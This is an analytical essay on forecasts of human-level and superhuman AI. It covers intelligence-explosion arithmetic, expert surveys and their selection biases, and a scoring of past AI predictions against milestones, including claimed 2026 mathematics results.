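| 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
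| 3 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 66.5 |

The first step takes two years in both processes, although by the tenth step one is more than seven times as fast as the other. Slightly superhuman AI requires only the first step, so an argument that k is larger than r counts against an explosion but doesn't change when slightly superhuman AI would arrive.

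Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for a singularity, which Chalmers quotes, is a special case. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' thinking time. Once the researchers are machines, each doubling also makes them think twice as fast, so successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. Here T is two years, k is 1 and r is 2, so the total never exceeds four years.

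Diminishing returns could allow AI to become slightly superhuman but never go much further. In Chalmers's example, successive gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on continue forever but compound to only about 21%.

In real research, both k and r would change along the way, and physical limits would end the process long before an infinite number of steps. The calculation also doesn't determine how long T is. If something made the human level unusually hard to pass, the first step could take a century. So a skeptic about slightly superhuman AI has to explain what would make that level so hard to pass.

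### Is there a barrier at the human level?

It would be an unlikely accident if evolution had stopped at the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers considers two other ways progress could stop at the human level. People might be at a local peak, meaning smarter minds are possible but no easy path leads to them from minds like ours. Or humans might be able to create intelligence up to exactly their own level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and GreaterWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* likewise says there is almost no basis for such a ceiling.

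What we know of brains supports the view that this step is not especially hard. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a fairly modest difference in size, along with some changes in organization, was enough to produce science. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, so biology allows larger brains than ours. The idea that human intelligence is a local peak, where any small change makes it worse, is harder to dismiss for biological brains, since evolution can't redesign them from scratch. But it has little bearing on neural networks, which have a different structure and learn differently.

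Chalmers also gives a positive argument, based on what he calls extendible methods. A method of producing intelligence is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligence. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have a more intelligent child. Brain emulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programmers can almost always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. If such a method produces human-level AI, an improved version of it should soon produce more intelligent AI.

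Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the argument applies to them. Its weak point is that the method may no longer be easy to extend by the time machines reach the human level. Developers might get there only after using nearly all the chips and electricity they can afford and finding the simplest improvements to their algorithms. They could still extend the method, but only as fast as companies built power stations and chip factories. This is probably the most realistic way for the first step to be slow, and it would delay slightly superhuman AI by years or decades without ruling it out.

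Machines could also outperform people without any new insight into intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, cited in the GreaterWrong article, list advantages that a human-level AI would have. Its owners could give it more computing power, copy it and edit it, and it could communicate faster than people do. A human expert takes decades to train, and that training is lost when the expert dies. Once a company had trained one expert machine, it could run as many copies as its computers could handle.

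Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, which is reasonable if the question is how well a machine thinks. But the definitions of HLMI and LEAP's AGI are about performance and cost. A machine that understood the law as well as a good lawyer, read a thousand pages in a minute and remembered them all would be better than the lawyer at much legal work. Under these definitions, part of the step beyond human level could take almost no extra work.

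But copying has limits. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky, replying to Chollet, takes this as evidence that people combine their abilities badly, since they can share thoughts only through slow speech and writing. Copies of an AI could communicate faster, but they would share blind spots, so a thousand of them might all overlook the same move. Copying should therefore help most with work that people can divide into parts or check easily.

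How far machines could surpass the best people is a separate question. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that extra intelligence soon stops being useful, because small uncertainties grow quickly as anyone tries to predict further ahead. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think people are close to them.

Sotala describes expertise as a combination of recognizing patterns and running mental simulations. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's simulations usually involve only about three causes and six stages, probably because working memory is limited. A machine could keep track of many more. It could also research several parts of a question at once, whereas a person who looks into a detail may lose track of the whole question.

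Sotala's best evidence that this would help comes from a forecasting tournament, which gave perfect forecasts a score of 0 and always answering 50% a score of 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most of the questions were outside their expertise, and some of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. A moderate improvement in method therefore roughly tripled how far ahead they could forecast with the same accuracy.

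But the superforecasters are people, so their success shows that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit without showing that a machine could beat the best human forecasters. Some subjects may be impossible for anyone to excel at. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. So a slightly superhuman AI might be much better than people at engineering but no better at predicting revolutions.

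### What researchers expect after human-level AI

The main surveys asked about a much larger step, from HLMI to AI vastly better than people. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions.

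| Survey and group | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom, philosophy of AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

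The people from AGI conferences again strongly affected Müller and Bostrom's overall figure. Without them, the 30-year result would be close to the ESPAI's.

The two surveys also measure from different starting points. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only has to match a typical human in most professions, so their 30 years cover both the first small step above people and the much larger one after it. The most-cited authors still gave a 50% chance that both would happen in that time. The ESPAI's HLMI already beats human workers at every task, so the first small step is already complete, and respondents were estimating how likely machines are to go from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman.

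Grace and colleagues also asked ESPAI respondents how likely global technological progress was to become dramatically faster after HLMI. The median answers, 20% within two years and 80% within 30, were higher than those for vastly better AI. Respondents may have thought that large numbers of slightly superhuman machines could transform technology without becoming vastly more intelligent.

A third question described the argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up further progress, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The word "could" makes this answer hard to interpret, because someone might agree that the feedback could be that strong and still think it probably won't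 be. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029. That would mean at least as much progress in some two-year period as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

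The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. More exactly, the growth is how many times the old model's computing power developers would have needed to match the new model with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger computer.

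The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold speed-up, and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may have already expected AI to pass that test, or thought other bottlenecks would still hold progress back. When both groups instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

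METR calls these results only suggestive. The experts were not a representative sample, and there were only eight of them, so one or two people could shift the median a lot. Everyone answered before evaluators found in 2026 that AI research was speeding up.

Researchers' opinions also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting with AI development to doing it independently, but disagreed about what would happen next. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they may also have more reason to believe their work is important.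 Still, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The possibility of an intelligence explosion has also become a more respectable subject. In 2012, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman reported on an AAAI panel that regretted the tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI. Horvitz has since co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose other authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

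## Whose forecasts do the surveys collect, and how much weight does their expertise deserve?

In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. Two to three months later, LEAP's experts put it at 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. The choice of people can therefore matter as much as the wording of the question. Survey respondents are a selected group, because they chose to work on the subject, the surveyors invited them, and they replied. Even without that selection, people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting it.

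### Who gets an invitation, and who answers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* invited 549 people to take its survey in 2012 and 2013. Those who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted were much more likely to reply. The response rate was 65% for the AGI conferences and 49% for the philosophy conference, but 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek AI association. Attendees of the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. They also gave the earliest dates, so the overall date of 2040 would probably have been later if everyone had replied.

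Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it "a waste of time". If other skeptics felt the same way, the survey missed them. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and the years they gave for a 50% chance were all earlier than their group's mean, though one was later than the group's median. This is weak evidence that the survey didn't miss skeptics, because the other 25 still didn't answer, and someone as hostile as Dreyfus would be among the last to do so.

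The ESPAI's surveyors had less influence over who took part, because they invited everyone they could reach who had published at certain venues. The choice of venues hardly affected the HLMI date. In 2023, the forecasts of authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four added venues differed by about three months. The rule still left out people who did not publish, such as company researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

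To learn who had ignored the invitation, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. They used public information to guess each person's gender, region, employer, citation count and the year they started a PhD.

| Group | How well represented among those who replied | Link with the HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-responders | None reported |
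| Women | 66% as common as among non-responders | None reported |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee | No significant effect of citation count |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee | People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner |

### Which gaps could move the date of 2047?

The shortage of replies from Asia should have made the headline date slightly too late. About 39% of the respondents whose region is known took their first degree in Asia. If such people were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, their true share was about 46%. Adding seven percentage points of people who expect HLMI 11 years sooner would move the average by less than a year. (This is rough, because the response check recorded where people were, not where they studied.)

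The shortage of industry researchers can't have mattered much either. If a quarter of non-responders worked in industry, and industry researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else, correcting the imbalance would make the date about ten months earlier. For highly cited authors, Grace and colleagues compared groups of only 53 to 63 people each, so they could have missed a real difference of several years. But only a very large difference would change the headline date by much.

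A more serious possibility is that people's opinions about AI affected whether they replied. The 15% who replied gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. If the other 85% would have given 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 33%, and the 50% date would be many years later. Comparing jobs and citation counts can't detect this, since people with the same job and citation count can disagree completely about AI.

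Enthusiasts probably did not dominate the survey, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain it would come by 2047, leaving them out would lower the average only from 50% to 46%. But the 7.6% figure doesn't show whether skeptics stayed away, and it weakens the case for trusting the answers, because so few respondents had thought a great deal about the question.

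LEAP's panelists probably think harder about their forecasts than respondents to the ESPAI, which took about 16 minutes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

### People who chose the subject

Career choices probably made the AGI-09 participants more optimistic than other researchers, and a perfect response rate would not remove this effect. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public predictions made since 2000 by 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. The median year by which the AGI researchers thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist was 2033, compared with 2051 for the others.

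Public statements are also a skewed sample of opinion, because people with a surprising view have more reason to announce it. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people tended to give dates around a decade later than public statements did, although some surveys showed no difference. For example, participants surveyed at AGI-09 gave 2040, compared with 2033 in public statements by similar people.

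The safety leaders had attended, or were about to attend, the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. For these respondents, AGI meant AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

| Group | Date of survey | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
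|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 2030 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | – | 2047 |

Differences between the definitions probably don't explain a 17-year gap. The safety leaders' definition is easier to meet in one way, because it allows for a tenth of jobs that AI still can't do. But it also covers more than computer work, which makes it harder to meet, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. LEAP's panelists also had to allow time for most of the panel to agree that AGI existed.

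Selection is a more likely explanation. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make AI safety a career, so people with late dates rarely become safety leaders. The safety leaders also agreed closely. The middle half of their 50% dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. But many of them know one another and read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among 59 strangers who had studied the question separately. They could still be right, because they follow AI closely and a person can join a field because the evidence for its importance is good.

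Profession seems to matter less within LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together, and superforecasters no longer look like the more skeptical group. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while the tournament's five AI specialists gave 46%. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters named a slightly earlier year for AGI than its experts did. However, the two questions differ, and five specialists is a very small sample.

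### When expert judgment works

The best-known evidence against expert forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who gave advice or commentary on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. Forecasters who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

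These were political forecasts, but experts do well in fields such as weather forecasting, where the same task recurs and feedback is quick. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists other conditions that psychologists have linked to good expert judgment, such as being able to break a problem into parts and check intuitions against objective analysis. The arrival of AGI would be a first, and someone forecasting it may retire before learning whether the forecast was right. This task clearly meets only one condition on the list, which is that people expect some errors.

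Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish insight from "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of routine work. Managers can often estimate how long a video game will take to make because they have seen similar projects, but nobody can estimate in this way how long a new idea will take. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved when they wrote in 2012. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem like that.

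Experts might forecast AGI reasonably well if it requires only more chips and electricity, but their forecasts should be very uncertain if it requires an unknown number of new ideas. The AAAI's 2025 survey on scaling up current methods suggests that experts disagree about which is true.

Forecasters can make their task easier by predicting intermediate steps and checking those predictions. The ESPAI collects such predictions through 39 questions about particular tasks. But accurate forecasts about translation or computer games would be only partial evidence that respondents can predict the date of HLMI, because they don't seem to work out that date from their forecasts for separate tasks.

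### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 public predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they described as coming from experts with 33 from non-experts.

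Expert and non-expert predictions looked nearly the same. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Predictions fifty years apart were common. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence that experts were better than other people at predicting when AI would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding.

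The comparison was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It instead had one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument, and exactly 62 predictions had that label. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

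Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people did for a living:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers made predictions similar to those of futurists, while people outside AI, AGI and futurism were much more skeptical. These differences don't show that the experts were more accurate. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favor dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", but it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among AGI researchers.

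AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years from the collection, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as far away as later ones did, except that all six made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. Neither the original collection nor AI Impacts' version supports the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. In AI Impacts' version, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait was almost zero.

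The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction from 1975 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 37 years ahead. Longer-range predictions from 1975 may have been just as bad, but their dates had not yet arrived, so the failed predictions are a sample of short-range ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if this sample looks like the full set, past and present predictions probably differed, which would be mildly good news for present ones. The direct comparison of predictions before and after 2000 suggests the opposite.

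A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leaves open whether the ESPAI's date moved to 2047 because of real progress or because of the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys count against habit, since the expected wait in both was well over 25 years. But the wait was 24 years in both the 2023 survey and LEAP's 2026 forecast. If LEAP's date moves a year later with every year that passes, habit will become the better explanation.

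### The case for listening anyway

Researchers know things that outsiders don't, such as which methods have failed and which problems recently became easier. Armstrong and colleagues are very critical of expert predictions, but they concede that judgment built up over years of related work "may be the best tool available". They also found that choosing experts by their credentials can go wrong. Dreyfus, a philosopher and an outsider, was closer to the truth about AI's early methods than the field's founders at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who should have been the most reliable judges.

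Asking many people avoids having to pick the right one. Grace and colleagues note that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. How much averaging helps depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose that each person's date has a typical error of σ years, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The typical error of the average of n dates is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

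If each person's forecast is typically off by 20 years (σ = 20) and the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average of 21 people is typically off by 4.4 years and the average of 1,714 people by six months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25 (ρ = 0.25), the averages are typically off by 10.7 years and 10 years, so the much larger survey is hardly better. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same product launches, so their errors are surely related.

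Forecasts from explicit models are not obviously better than surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which a model that compares AI training with the computation done by brains and evolution gave a median of 2052, one based on progress toward brain emulation gave 2064, and one that counted the insights still needed gave a date after 3000. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions, and choosing those assumptions also takes expert judgment.

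### Surveys, trends and proven forecasters

Trends are most useful for things that people already measure. The length of software task that the best model can complete with 80% success doubled roughly every four months between March 2025 and May 2026, when it reached just over three hours. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away, so even at one doubling a year, models would reach it by autumn 2027. Yet according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Unless there is a specific reason to expect a sudden slowdown, the trend is a better guide here than either group's forecast.

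But nobody knows what length of software task would amount to AGI, or whether any length would. Armstrong and Sotala similarly criticized people who predicted AI from Moore's law for assuming that enough computing power would produce intelligence, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on geopolitical questions that had answers within a few years. 80,000 Hours warns that this skill may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, so neither group has clearly earned more trust.

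A reader who wants a single number has to weight the two groups. LEAP's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The safety leaders weren't asked about that year, but they gave a 50% chance by 2033. If they would have given 75% by 2039, equal weights yield 47.5%, and giving LEAP three times as much weight yields about 34%. Giving LEAP more weight seems more reasonable, because joining it depends less on already believing that AGI is near. Someone who thinks both experts and superforecasters have been too slow to recognize AI progress could reasonably weight the groups more equally.

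## Which forecasts can already be checked, and how accurate were they?

A record of past forecasts is better evidence of forecasting skill than a career in AI, and enough of the surveys' shorter-range predictions can now be checked to give a partial record. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted progress on individual tasks fairly accurately. Forecasts made since 2022 have mostly underestimated the speed of progress, with the largest errors in mathematics.

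### How to score a probability

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 ESPAI this way, notes that random guesses would get about 0.33.

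One early event doesn't refute a forecast that gave it a 10% chance, because such events should happen one time in ten. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, and those probabilities are right, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen but only about a 1 in 400 chance that seven or more will. Seven would therefore be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low. The evidence would be much weaker if a single advance had caused all seven. AI milestones often share a cause, since one new model can pass several in the same month.

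A list of long-range forecasts that AI has already beaten will always make forecasters look too pessimistic, because a milestone predicted for 2045 could have arrived early by December 2026 but can't be late yet. A fair check covers every milestone in a survey and compares the number reached with the number that respondents expected by now.

### The AGI-09 milestones

The median respondent at AGI-09 gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 20% by 2025, when Jones and Bergen published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In their controlled trials, each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person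 who used internet slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

The effect of the instruction supports the AGI-09 respondents who said that a machine would have to fake human imperfections. But the trials used a five-minute test, and Baum and the Goertzels had preferred an hour-long one. The median date was 15 years too late for the short test. The trials don't show how accurate it is for an hour-long test with judges who know AI well.

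Machines reached the third-grade milestone around when many respondents expected. About 38% of respondents had named a date ten to twenty years ahead, and by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was solving over 90% of a standard set of grade-school math problems. One respondent had predicted that better language processing might get a program through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as the child. This fits the 2023 systems, which could pass school exams but made mistakes about everyday situations that few children would make.

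Seven of the 21 respondents expected Nobel-quality science within about twenty years. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that would earn a mathematician the field's highest honors. The evidence from laboratory science is weaker. Two developers of AlphaFold shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but people had chosen the problem and designed the program to solve it. The seven respondents were therefore right about mathematics, but their forecast for science in general is still unresolved.

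### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

The 2016 ESPAI asked about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to. To allow for that year, Levermore took the chance the median respondent gave of each task being feasible within five and a half years, and compared it with what laboratories had made public after six and a half years, in February 2023.

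| Chance given to the task | Number of tasks | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Respondents expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. The respondents' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to be feasible 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so on average they judged the pace well.

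The respondents were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. They scored 0.21, and giving every task their average forecast of 29% would have scored about 0.215, which is hardly worse. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because Levermore had only three points for each task and rounded down between them, so an actual forecast of 45% counted as 10%. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was much worse, at 0.31, which suggests that respondents did know something about the order.

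The scoring also involves judgment. A few months after ChatGPT came out, Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, and many teachers would have disagreed. Levermore estimated that AI could do between 7 and 15 of the tasks by then. If the number was 7, the respondents were too optimistic about the speed of AI progress, and if it was 15, they were much too pessimistic.

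Progress was faster than expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics. The median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by early 2022, but none could by then. Respondents to the later surveys seem to have noticed such delays. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that the dates for 15 of them had moved later.

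### Mathematics "without more input from humans"

The ESPAI's largest errors are in mathematics. The table compares three mathematical tasks with three robot tasks. The 2016 dates are the median answers Levermore lists, and the 2023 dates come from averaged curves, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

| Task | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
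| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | By 2033 | Reached in December 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2045 | Mostly reached in October 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem | Not asked | 2050 | Reached by October 2026 |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | By 2033 | Not reached by February 2023 |
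| Wire a new house | Not asked | 2040 | Open |

The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for North American college students. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver program solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 contest, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It finished eight within the time that students had. Eight perfect solutions are worth 80 of the 120 points, which is a very high score but probably not the best of the year. The program may therefore have fallen just short of the milestone under exam conditions, but the survey question had no time limit.

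The theorem milestone requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove results that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The model certainly produced results routinely, but people had supplied the problems, so it did not clearly meet the requirement to generate the theorems. A forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence also had trouble judging a prediction about mathematics. In January 2026 the forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, later decided that the prediction had failed, and then found on a closer look that the result was more ambiguous.

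The third task gives a system a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and asks it to "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this task within 27 years, three years longer than for HLMI. The two forecasts are compatible, because a machine could do mathematics better than any person and still need years for a problem no one has solved. Three results from the autumn of 2026 are relevant to this task.

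**Navier–Stokes.** On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the official problem statement allows such a force. The agents may have had a valuable human hint. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

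On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the community that maintains the language certified it the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result clearly fails the survey's condition because an expert helped steer the work.

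**The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** In papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), the main result has a Lean proof. The conjecture isn't a Millennium problem, but the survey asked only for a long-standing problem "such as" those. It is less clear how much direction people gave the model.

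The October manuscripts fit the survey's wording best. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This closely matches the survey's description of a list of problems and no further help, although most of the problems were less famous than the Millennium problems. AI had therefore very probably reached the milestone by October 2026, three years after the survey, regardless of the truth about Navier–Stokes. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible up to a year before a laboratory does it, so the milestone became feasible even earlier.

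The published results give only the 50% date for this forecast, but the simple curve from the example of Ana, Omar and Ruth can show roughly how surprising the result was. With a 50% date 27 years away, that curve gives a chance of about 7% in the first three years, so the result was a big surprise but not an impossible one. For publishable theorems, the 2016 respondents did better than their 50% date of 2066 suggests, because they also gave a 10% chance by 2026.

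### LEAP's forecasts after a year

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI's solution came about a year after the survey. The Riemann proof also counts, because this question allowed human partners as long as the AI's contribution was essential.

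The forecasts may take a while to formally resolve. According to the reference site MathWorld, Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Some panelists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 for this reason. If the question depends on the prize, their 2027 forecast could still turn out right. But most readers would take a forecast about whether AI will *solve* a problem to be about the mathematics, not the prize.

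The panelists' written reasons are more informative than the numbers. Many skeptics thought that current language models could not produce the "deep conceptual breakthroughs" required, and several expected that entirely new designs would be needed. One cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. About a year later, the argument that such work was too hard for current methods had proved wrong for mathematics. Optimists often cited the chief executive of DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving a problem later identified as Navier–Stokes. That problem was solved, but by a different company and a couple of months later than he had predicted.

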